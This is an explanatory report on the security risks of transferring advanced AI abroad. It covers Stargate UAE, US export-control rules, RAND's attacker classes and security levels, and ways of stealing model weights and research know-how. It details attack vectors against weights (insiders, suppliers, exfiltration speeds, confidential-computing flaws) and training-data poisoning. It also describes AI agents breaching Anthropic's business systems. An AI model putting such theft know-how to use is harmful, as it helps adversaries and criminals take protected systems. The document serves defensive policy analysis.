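# Risks of transferring advanced AI abroad: theft, leakage to adversaries and use for repression

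## What is transferred, and how it can go wrong

Countries that lead in artificial intelligence sell it abroad in several forms. An American company may ship AI chips (processors built to train or run AI models) to a foreign buyer, build a data centre abroad, or sell foreign customers access to its models over the internet. With any of these sales, a thief may copy the technology, a rival state may get hold of it, or the buyer's own government may use it against its citizens. Governments respond mainly with export controls, which are legal rules that forbid sending an item to certain places or buyers, or require a licence first. Most of the dispute is over American technology sold to the Gulf states and Southeast Asia, which the US government worries could reach China, its rival.

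### A data centre in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025 the presidents of the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Its first big project is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster. Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE* reports that G42, an Emirati state-backed AI company, builds the site, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, Nvidia supplies the AI systems, and Cisco supplies the network. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI set a first target of ten such partnerships with other countries and regions.

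A gigawatt measures electricity, so analysts have to estimate how many chips it can power. Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025) gives an estimate from the market-research firm TrendForce: a server of the planned type holds 72 chips and draws about 140 kilowatts, so the first 200 megawatts could power about 1,400 servers, or 100,000 chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images and company disclosures, estimates that the same phase will have the processing speed of 253,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Its *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that phase for December 2026 and the equivalent of about two million H100s by early 2028. It lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as the user. Epoch's latest satellite image dates from November 2025.

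*The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the UAE is redesigning the campus as a network of smaller, hardened sites. Iranian attacks in March 2026 had damaged two Amazon data centres in the country, and a month later Iran's armed forces named Stargate as a target. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan. Missile strikes are a real danger of building abroad, but they are a separate problem from theft or misuse because they destroy the technology rather than transfer it to anyone.

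Microsoft's operation in the UAE is further along. Microsoft (2025) reports that American licences let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips there, and that a further licence in September 2025 covered 60,400 more. The older A100 has a bit under a third of the H100's speed, so the total is roughly 26,000 H100-equivalents, about a tenth of the first phase of Stargate UAE. Microsoft uses these chips to offer customers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

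The chips run a model, which is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets those numbers. The computer works through huge amounts of data, repeatedly comparing the model's output with the wanted result and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. When the finished model is run, the chips use the weights to compute an answer to each question, without changing them. Training and running a model both use compute, or processing power, but training a frontier model (one at or near the best capability available at the time) takes an enormous amount of it in one coordinated effort, while each answer takes little.

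Epoch's figures imply that the first phase of Stargate UAE could perform about 5 × 10^20 operations a second at its theoretical peak. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold American regulators set in 2025, would take a little over two days. At a third of the peak, it would take about a week. The partners' announced uses mostly involve running models for customers, but the same chips could also train models.

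Microsoft does not state where it keeps the weights of the models it offers in the UAE. But a model's weights must be loaded into a chip's memory to run, so serving a model from chips in the UAE requires a copy in the country, at least while the service runs. Anyone who obtains that copy and has enough chips can run the model without its developer and train away its safeguards. This risk applies to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Theft is not a concern for open-weight models, because their developers have published the weights for anyone to download.

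Customers who pay for access to a model send it questions and receive answers, but they never hold its weights. If they collect enough answers, they can use them to train a model of their own, without any break-in. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. It usually produces an imitation that does well on the kinds of questions the customer asked.

Companies can also transfer knowledge through their staff abroad. Microsoft reports almost 1,000 employees and related staff in the UAE, nearly 100 of them engineers. It also reports a research lab in Abu Dhabi whose specialists work on large models and on post-training, the later stage of training that turns a raw model into a usable product. Such staff may know algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Microsoft's account doesn't suggest that its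 Abu Dhabi staff know how to build a frontier model, but the more research a company moves abroad, the more of this knowledge goes with it.

### Three harms, and the routes to them

People who object to such exports often conflate three risks that harm different groups. Theft of intellectual property hurts the developer, who paid for research that a competitor now gets cheaply. Leakage to an adversary hurts the exporting country and its allies, because the adversary gains military, intelligence or economic capability. Misuse by the recipient government hurts people under its power, such as dissidents it tracks or minorities it profiles.

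A single event can cause more than one of these harms. If Chinese intelligence copied an American model's weights in Abu Dhabi, that would be both theft and leakage. But leakage can happen without theft, since a Chinese company might rent and pay for time on chips in a third country. Misuse can happen without any breach, since the government responsible may be the customer the exporter meant to serve. Locks, guards and encryption therefore help a lot against theft, somewhat against leakage and hardly at all against misuse.

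| Asset | Theft of intellectual property | Leakage to an adversary | Misuse by the recipient government |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | A minor concern: the buyer pays for the hardware | Smugglers move chips onward; restricted customers rent them over a network | The state runs surveillance or military systems on them |
| Model weights | Hackers or insiders copy them | An adversary runs the copy on its own chips | The host state seizes a copy and removes the safeguards |
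| Paid access | A customer distils the model | Restricted users buy access through intermediaries | Agencies use the model to monitor people or write propaganda |
| Staff know-how | Employees take trade secrets to a competitor | An adversary's laboratories recruit them | The state hires them to build its own systems |

The host state, meaning the country where the chips or data centre are located, can buy the service, steal from it, or knowingly let others steal from it. Unlike an ordinary hacker, it also controls the local police, courts and power supply.

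The assets also differ in how far an exporter can undo a mistake. A provider can close a customer's account the same day. Chips stay abroad, but they age, and their owner needs spare parts and newer models. Copied weights can't be recalled, and the developer may not notice the loss because it still has the original. Know-how is just as hard to recall, though it becomes outdated as the field advances. A modest chance of losing weights may therefore deserve more attention than a larger chance that a customer abuses an account.

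### How an export control works

American controls on AI chips are part of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. To find out whether a shipment needs permission, an exporter checks the item, the destination and the end user, and then the licence.

A company exporting a server full of Nvidia chips to Abu Dhabi in 2025 first finds the item's classification number. Chips above a set performance fall under 3A090, and computers containing them fall under 4A090. US export regulations also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology or equipment.

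Whether an export needs a licence also depends on its destination, and BIS sorts countries into groups for this purpose. Group D:5 contains the countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The UAE was then in group D:4, for which advanced chips also needed a licence. The end user can change whether a licence is needed. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the copy of the January 2025 rule in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, repeatedly classifies a company by where its ultimate parent is headquartered, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese.

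If the exporter needs a licence, BIS reviews the application under a declared policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or case-by-case review. BIS can also attach conditions to the licence. Microsoft says its licences for the UAE came with cybersecurity and national-security requirements. For some transactions, a licence exception lets the exporter ship without applying if it meets stated terms. After export, reselling the chips to another country or transferring them to another user in the same country can require new permission.

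This scheme works better for physical goods than for services. Remote access lets customers use chips in another country over a network, so no chip crosses a border. A lawful buyer can also start serving different customers long after the chips are delivered. And BIS has to discover a violation before it can punish anyone.

### The American rules since 2022

BIS issued the first broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022. They restricted chips that reached two thresholds, one for processing speed and one for the speed of links to other chips. BIS scored processing speed by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it processed, and set the threshold at 4,800. Nvidia's A100 scores 4,992 and the H100 about 15,800. Nvidia continued selling to China legally with the A800 and H800, which kept the fast processors but had slower links.

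In October 2023 BIS dropped the test based on the speed of links between chips and added one based on performance relative to chip area, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. It also extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. From then on, a Gulf data centre of any size needed US government approval.

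The Biden administration's last move, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, was much wider. Usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, it took effect on 13 January 2025, with 15 May as the main compliance date, according to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress. The trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes a worldwide system with three groups of countries. Companies in 18 allied and partner countries could receive chips under a licence exception. Arms-embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial. Every other country got an allocation, and BIS would presume approval until the country had used it up and refuse after that. Another exception exempted small orders from the allocation, up to 26.9 million performance points per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H100s.

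The rule also put model weights under export control for the first time, with their own classification number, 4E091. It covered closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. It exempted open-weight models, and closed models less capable than the best open-weight one, because an adversary could already download a comparable or better model for free. The control also applied to modified copies, so exporters could not avoid it by fine-tuning a model (training it a little further) first. Companies from the allied group could still store controlled weights in most other countries, but only in facilities that met specified security guidelines.

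None of this took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, would not enforce it in the meantime, and would write a replacement, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported. The text remained in the regulations, and the law firm Pillsbury said companies were left to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. BIS sent a follow-up rule for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). On 19 November 2026, a new rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including 4E091. The new rule's main purpose is to require a licence for overseas data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*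 (2026).

In January 2026, BIS also moved some chip sales to China, including sales of Nvidia's H200, to case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). In July, it relaxed the rules for the UAE (*Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026).

Chips remain under detailed export controls, but no American export classification now singles out the weights of the most capable models, even though weights are far easier to carry away. Their protection abroad depends largely on the security terms that BIS attaches to chip approvals and on private agreements, such as the one between Microsoft and G42, which covers cybersecurity, physical security, technology transfer and checks on customers. Microsoft, which has a commercial interest in the sales, says that the agreement is binding and that the American and Emirati governments helped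 to shape it.

### Likelihood and added harm

How much any of these routes should count against an export depends on how likely the route is to work and how much harm the transfer adds to what would happen without it. People tend to argue about the likelihood and forget to ask how much harm the transfer adds.

Suppose, with invented figures, that thieves have a 5 per cent chance each year of copying a model kept only in American data centres, and a 7 per cent chance once another copy runs in Abu Dhabi. The export would then add two percentage points to the annual risk of theft. If the thieves' government could already download an open-weight model nearly as good, a successful theft would give it only a slightly better model.

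The same reasoning applies to a repressive buyer, where it depends on what other suppliers offer. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, argues that the Gulf deals tie the region's digital infrastructure to American suppliers instead of Chinese ones, and that the opportunity to do this may be short because Chinese chips and cloud services are improving. If that is right, an American refusal might only lead the buyer to use Chinese equipment instead. CSET also warns that without effective oversight and continuing American leverage, the deals could become American in name only. How good the Chinese substitute is and whether American conditions would restrain the buyer are empirical questions, and the answers may well differ between a chatbot, a camera network and a hundred thousand chips.

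Much of the evidence on both questions comes from parties with something to gain. Chipmakers and cloud companies profit from exports, AI developers profit when governments hold back their competitors, and governments defend their current policies. A smuggling conviction proves that somebody moved chips illegally, but an indictment is an accusation, a chip count from satellite images is an estimate, and an unnamed official's remark about spying may be only a suspicion.

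## Theft of model weights from data centres abroad

The weights are the most valuable thing an exporter can put in a foreign data centre, because one file holds the results of everything the developer spent on training. RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, cites estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of years of chip time and $78 million to train, and that Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. The developers also needed huge amounts of data and extensive research into training methods. A thief who copies the weights gets the benefit of all this without paying for it.

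To use the copy, the thief needs chips to run it and a description of the model's architecture, meaning how its numbers fit together, but neither is much of an obstacle. In 2024 RAND estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. The architecture is a far smaller secret than the weights, many engineers have to know it, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights.

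The size of model weights makes them harder to steal. Frontier models take up terabytes (trillions of bytes), whereas an employee can memorise a training technique and leave with it. Most users also need only the model's answers, so a developer can let them query it through a narrow software interface without giving them access to the weights.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

Most discussion of weight theft takes its terms from RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which those estimates appear. RAND interviewed 32 experts: 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), six national-security officials, six security-industry specialists, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two insider-threat specialists.

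With help from experts, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine groups. Four of the groups are conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, abusing passwords and other credentials, breaking the access-control system, and finding a way around it. The other five are attacks specific to AI software, unusual access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical entry, compromised suppliers, and the use of people through bribery, blackmail or planted employees. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real-world use, if several experts said it had been used, or if most of the experts who commented thought the attack was new but likely.

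RAND then sorted attackers by the resources behind a single operation, and defined a security level to match each class.

| Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Typical actors | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
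| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus decades of state preparation | The most capable states, on their top priorities | SL5 |

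Each level demands much more than the last. SL2 mostly requires ordinary good practice, applied consistently. At SL3, a developer cuts the number of people with access to the weights, lets them work only through software that makes copying hard, and checks its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. SL4 adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave. SL5 keeps the stored weights on a network with no outside connection, behind eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3 and four at SL4. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

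### What the experts thought states could do

RAND also asked its experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector. For a state's top-priority operations (OC5), they put the chance above 80 per cent on 20 of the 38 vectors, and at 40 per cent or more on all but two. For the standard operations of capable intelligence agencies (OC4), they put it above 80 per cent on nine. For criminal groups and insiders, they put it above 80 per cent on only two, which were tricking staff and widening access the attackers already had.

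The vectors that bear most on a foreign data centre got these scores:

| Attack vector | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromising services or equipment the organisation uses | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing staff | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting an agent hired | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Evading physical access controls | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
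| Defeating protection built into the hardware | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Military takeover | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% |

RAND's scores give the chance that an attack brings the attacker one useful step closer to the weights, not the chance of stealing a model, which usually takes several steps. If a theft needed four independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, the attacker would complete all four about 41 per cent of the time. RAND also assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only SL1 security, which is weaker than one would expect of a frontier developer. However, each score describes a single operation, and a state can try again. With three independent attempts, each with a 41 per cent chance of success, the attacker would succeed at least once about 79 per cent of the time.

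The scores are expert judgements, not measurements. The experts gave fairly similar answers on conventional hacking but disagreed most about the risks that matter most abroad, which are physical entry, suppliers and the recruitment of insiders. They also disagreed more about states than about criminals. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

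Some of the lower scores are probably too low now. In 2024 the experts gave amateurs no more than a 20 per cent chance of finding and using a zero-day, a software flaw the maker does not yet know about. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that somebody had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel. The kernel is the core of an operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers. AI models have improved a great deal since then, and a small group of attackers can use them to do work that used to take a large group.

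### What changes when the site is abroad

A remote hacker can attack a server in Abu Dhabi in much the same way as one in Texas, so for such an attacker a copy of the weights abroad mainly adds another target. The extra copy can still matter a lot if the people guarding it are less careful. RAND lists additional, less secure copies as a separate attack vector, and estimates that both classes of state attacker have more than an 80 per cent chance of exploiting such a copy.

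Physical access changes much more. A foreign agent entering an American data centre has to get past the guards and risks arrest. At a site abroad, the local intelligence service may not need to evade the guards, because the government can license the firm that employs them, send in safety inspectors, or order the police to stay away. RAND's scores for physical entry do not reflect this, since most of its analysis of states assumes a foreign power working in secret.

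Local staff and contractors at a data centre abroad are more exposed to pressure than American staff at home. A data centre needs technicians, electricians, cleaners and security guards, and most of them live under the host state's laws, often with their families. A security service can put pressure on even a loyal employee by threatening a job, a residence permit or a relative. The difference from an American site is one of degree, since American AI companies already employ a very high proportion of technical staff who are not American citizens, as Thiergart notes. But vetting is harder abroad. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest security level, leaves open how a company should screen staff in its international offices to an equivalent standard.

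Suppliers are a similar problem. Abroad, many of the firms that pour the concrete, lay the cables, run the cooling plant and provide the network connection will be local. At Stargate UAE, the builder is G42. No public evidence shows that it has tried to steal anything. But whoever builds a data centre knows where the cables run and has had the chance to install equipment before the operator arrives. An outside attacker would have to work hard to get that knowledge and access.

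A host state that steals the weights itself, or quietly helps a thief, has all of these advantages at once. RAND's definition of an OC4 operation includes legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. A middling intelligence service may lack both in the United States but has them at home, so it may be a much more dangerous attacker there than its general ranking suggests. RAND warns that developers will have a significantly harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating this way at home, but it gives no separate scores for them.

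A host state would not necessarily want to steal the weights. A government that depends on American chips has a lot to lose if Washington catches it, and it may already have lawful use of the model. The greater worry is probably that a host ignores theft by a third country's agents, or that a few officials sell access without their government's approval. Open seizure of the site is a separate danger, because the exporter would at least know about it.

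### Getting a terabyte out of the building

Suppose a thief has broken into a server that holds one terabyte of weights and wants to send them out over the network. A byte is eight bits, so the file contains 8 trillion bits. The transfer time is the number of bits divided by the speed of the connection:

| Outgoing speed | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 800,000 seconds, or about nine days |
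| 1 gigabit per second | 8,000 seconds, or just over two hours |
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds |

A home broadband line can reach a gigabit per second, and a data centre's connections are far faster. Without a limit on outgoing data, a thief could finish copying a model's weights before anyone read the first alert. With a cap of 10 megabits per second, copying a one-terabyte model would take about nine days, which gives the security team time to notice. A larger model takes proportionally longer, but a thief who accepts a less precise copy, with fewer digits for each weight, has less to send. The cap therefore has to be low enough to delay the theft of even the smallest copy worth stealing.

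The cap also slows legitimate traffic. Ten megabits per second is enough for roughly 200,000 words of plain text, which is plenty for a research team, but a site that serves millions of customers, or produces images and video, would soon reach the limit. This may partly explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits. Some thought them an extremely useful defence that would barely affect normal use, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to normal use. A developer can limit the disruption by putting the cap around the few machines that hold the weights and doing as much processing as possible inside that boundary. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, for example, that the machines strip out a model's intermediate reasoning and send only the final answer.

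They want hardware, rather than software, to enforce the limit, so that it still holds if an intruder takes over the computers or nobody spots the theft. They do not set a figure, because the right one depends on the size of the model and how long the developer wants a theft to take.

A cap on outgoing network traffic does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. A terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, and someone with a plausible work order could wheel out an entire server. Such caps may be the best single defence against remote theft, but they are much less useful at a site where the attacker might control physical access.

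The usual protection against disk theft is to encrypt the weights and store the key elsewhere, so that the thief can't read them. But today's AI chips can only compute on unencrypted weights. While the model is running, the machine must hold both the key and the decrypted weights, and an attacker with access to it can try to steal either.

### Encrypting the weights while the chips use them

Confidential computing is meant to protect model weights by isolating them inside the chip, so that their security does not depend on trusting the rest of the server.

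1. The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into each chip.
2. When the chip starts up, it records which software it has loaded and signs the record with that key.
3. The developer, who may be on another continent, checks the signature. If the chip is genuine and the software is on the approved list, the developer releases the key to the weights.
4. The weights travel through the server in encrypted form, and the chip decrypts them internally. It blocks the server's main processor from reading its memory, and encrypts its results before they leave.

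If all of this works, a dishonest administrator or a hacker with an administrator's powers sees only scrambled data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step for protecting weights, and RAND made it part of SL4. But in mid-2024, RAND did not consider the technology ready for commercial use.

Protection in a data centre abroad should hold against someone with tools and physical access to the machine, but the makers of commercial AI chips do not promise that. Thiergart and colleagues reported in March 2026 that these companies leave physical attacks out of their threat models, the lists of dangers a product is supposed to withstand. They cite Nvidia's own documents, including a white paper from August 2025. The manufacturer may therefore not have tried to prevent an attack on the hardware by the owner of the building.

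Researchers have also found weaknesses that attackers can exploit without physically tampering with the hardware. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection of memory and the checking of software depend partly on the server's main processor, so an attacker who defeats the processor can undermine the AI chip as well. Current designs also have no defence against an attacker who combines several permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data. Researchers have proposed fixes for both problems. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, leaves the main processor out of the trusted part of the system and checks the order in which the chip carries out its tasks.

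To protect against physical attacks, Thiergart and colleagues call for tamper protection around every part of the chip where data exists in readable form, including the cores that do the calculating. Sensors would detect an attempt to open or probe the chip, and the chip could then erase its secrets. Engineers have to design these features into the silicon from the beginning, which takes years, so an operator cannot add them to chips already installed in Abu Dhabi.

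Hardware protection is still worth having, because attacking it is one of the few methods that RAND's experts doubted would work even for the best attackers. They gave a top-priority state operation a 40 to 60 per cent chance of success and a standard one 20 to 40 per cent. But again they were thinking mainly of a foreign agent working in secret. A host state could give its engineers months of undisturbed access and chips of the same type to practise on. G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE, so chips for practice would not be hard to find there.

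### How close anyone is to SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* is the most detailed public attempt to specify what would stop a top-priority state operation. It was written by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that Thiergart co-leads. About a hundred people contribute to the group's technical work, including security engineers from frontier developers. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding they need it. The standard's first draft has 43 controls, which supplement the many that American government systems already use. They cover only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

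Under the draft, a developer would keep its most sensitive weights in isolated enclaves, each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connections. Only software that the developer has tested and signed could run there. The rooms would have shielding against stray radio signals, interlocking doors that admit one authorised person at a time, and no ordinary windows. Nobody could work in them alone. Any transfer too large for the capped connection would have to travel on encrypted disks.

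This design is poorly suited to data centres abroad, which companies build to serve customers. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it for training and internal use, with a network the public cannot reach. A site that sells answers over the internet therefore could not meet the draft standard with the machines that serve its customers. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed whether a developer could still run models for customers at SL5 as an open question, and RAND had also concluded that this would need more research. For now, SL4 is probably the most that a commercial site abroad can aim for. It should stop most standard operations by capable intelligence agencies, but not a top-priority one, and RAND did not design it with a hostile landlord in mind.

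Staffing would also be difficult. The task force doubts that private companies can vet people well enough for SL5 without government help. That help is likely to be weaker abroad, because American agencies know less about a Malaysian or Emirati technician's past than about an American's, and the agency that knows the most belongs to the host state.

Developers appear to be some way below SL5 even at home. In May 2025, Thiergart said that developers did not publish their levels. She estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few might have begun on SL4, and some were much lower. RAND is similarly tentative in a later study on protecting know-how, writing that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" measures like those of the lower levels. If these estimates are right, developers were better protected than the average company in RAND's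 scoring, but could not expect to stop a capable intelligence agency.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, describes companies' published security policies as of about mid-2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2, which would not stop criminal groups or insiders, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI did not commit to any concrete security measure for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo also argued that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states. He and Thiergart campaign for more investment in security, so they have some reason to stress the gaps. But they also know the field well, and developers could rebut them by letting an outsider test and publish their security levels.

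Until protection improves, a developer's most dependable precaution is to choose which models it sends abroad. It can serve foreign customers with an older or smaller model and keep the weights of its best one at home. Foreign customers who want the best model would then get slower answers or no access to it.

### Known leaks

In its 2024 study, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time. The first was of Meta's Llama, in March 2023. Meta had offered the weights to approved researchers, and within days somebody posted them online for anyone to download. The second, in January 2024, was of a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak and blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer.

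In both cases, the weights leaked through people outside the company who had permission to use them, not through an attack on the developer's own servers. This matters for exports because every foreign partner with a copy of the weights is another group of people who can lose it. The cases are weaker evidence about today's closed models, because Meta had chosen to share Llama with many outsiders, and developers that keep their weights on their own machines are not taking the same risk.

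In October 2026, a security start-up called Cathedral used AI agents to get into Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party software. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. Anthropic also said its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, according to *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026), a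 summary of news coverage.

The intrusion supports RAND's view that suppliers are a weak point, and suggests that a small company with AI agents can now do what once took a larger team. It is also consistent with Anthropic keeping its weights well apart from its office systems, although the evidence for that separation is Anthropic's own statement. The intrusion did not test how well the weights are protected against a state, let alone at a site that the state controls.

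None of the three cases is a theft by a government, but such a theft could have happened without becoming public. The developer may never notice the copying, and a spy agency would have strong reasons to keep it secret and could run the copy on its own isolated machines. Many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

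Suppose, using invented figures, that an informed observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that some state has stolen a frontier model's weights, and a one-in-five chance that the public would have learned of such a theft. If no theft has been reported, the observer should lower the 30 per cent estimate only to about 26 per cent. The lack of reports is stronger evidence against such thefts being common. If states had stolen weights on ten separate occasions, each with a one-in-five chance of becoming public, the chance that all ten would stay secret would be about 11 per cent.

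The lack of reported thefts is also better evidence about criminals than about spies. A criminal who stole the weights of a leading model would probably try to sell them or demand a ransom, and either would be hard to hide for long. Data centres abroad have had little time to build a record. Epoch AI expected the first phase of Stargate UAE only in December 2026, so a lack of reported thefts there would so far mean very little.

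## Loss of research know-how through people

A developer can keep a model's weights on a few guarded machines, but engineers need the algorithmic insights behind the model every day, so these end up in source code, design documents, chat messages, slides and people's memories. Many of these insights also fit in small files. Two thousand pages of technical notes, saved as plain text, take up about 6 megabytes. A network cap of 10 megabits per second would delay the theft of a large model for days, but it would let those notes through in about five seconds. An employee can also explain some of the best ideas in conversation.

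RAND followed its study of model weights with one on research know-how, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). It covers everything from ways of training a model to ways of running it more cheaply, and finds no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is hard to carry away, but the central idea of the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

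### What an insight is worth

RAND cites an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, the compute a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months because of better algorithms. At that rate, a developer with the newer methods needs about 35 per cent of the original compute after one year and an eighth after two. If a laboratory with 100,000 H100 chips were two years behind in technique and obtained all the missing insights at once, it could get results that would have taken 800,000 chips with its old methods.

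A real thief would gain much less, because researchers publish many insights, rivals discover others on their own, and any single insight accounts for only part of the improvement. A theft that closed a six-month gap would be worth about as much as having 1.7 times the compute. The eight-month figure is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues, who estimated it in 2024, gave a range of roughly five to 14 months, so a two-year lead could be worth anywhere from three to 28 times the compute.

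Stolen weights are useful immediately, but a stolen research insight helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Anyone who has these can reuse the insight in every later model. A criminal gang that stole a training method would probably have to sell it, while a state with a large data centre could try it out. Exporting chips to a country therefore makes leaked know-how more valuable there.

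### How feasible the experts thought each route was

RAND consulted 20 specialists, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing, and interviewed eight experts at greater length. The specialists judged which attacks were feasible for each of RAND's five classes of attacker, and which security measures would stop those attacks. RAND turned their yes-or-no answers into five-point scores, then adjusted its proposed security levels where the defences looked too weak or too strong for the attacker.

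The study lists 44 attack vectors. RAND took 38 of them from its work on weights and added six that matter mainly for know-how:

- drawing secrets out of staff in seemingly innocent conversation
- learning them from former employees
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- hiding microphones or cameras inside a building
- watching or listening from outside
- poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks secrets

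The specialists rated attacks that work through people or exploit weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Amateurs mostly depend on carelessness, such as an employee who falls for a fake email or a former employee who talks too freely. Training an agent and getting them hired still takes a capable organisation and a lot of patience.

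These ratings are a rough guide to what could happen and give little indication of how often it does. A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish an easy attack from a barely possible one. RAND also lists only one AI researcher among the participants, most of whom worked in security and may be quicker to see a threat than to judge how useful a half-understood technique would be to a rival.

### What a foreign office adds

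Local hiring gives people lawful access to a company's systems, so the risk depends on what their accounts let them read. A technician who replaces cables in Abu Dhabi doesn't need training code, but a researcher at Microsoft's laboratory there, which works on post-training, needs to know at least some methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest paying particular attention to post-training insights, because a small team can apply them cheaply to a model that anyone can download. They also warn that an internal coding assistant that can search all of a company's code may show employees material that their own accounts can't open.

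Joint research spreads know-how further, because the partner's staff learn the methods with the developer's permission and the developer has little say over whom they work with next. Some Gulf institutions have research ties with China. A partner can also gain influence over the company as well as its staff. RAND describes investors and funders who seem harmless at first and later use their money to force access.

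A government may be able to recruit a researcher without any crime, by offering a higher salary, a senior post and plenty of chips. California generally doesn't let employers ban staff from joining a competitor, so developers rely on confidentiality agreements. However, former employees may not realise which parts of their knowledge are secret.

A state can put pressure on employees through their relatives even where the company has no local office, since an engineer in California may have parents in Riyadh or Beijing. The three main court cases all involve staff of companies in the San Francisco area. An office abroad gives a government more people to approach and makes them easier to reach, but American offices already hold most of the know-how. Moving a sales team abroad therefore adds little risk of this kind, though moving a research team can add a lot.

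### Google, Twitter and OpenAI

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* reports that he removed more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023, much of it to a personal cloud account. According to the indictment, he pasted the material into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them. Prosecutors said the material described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

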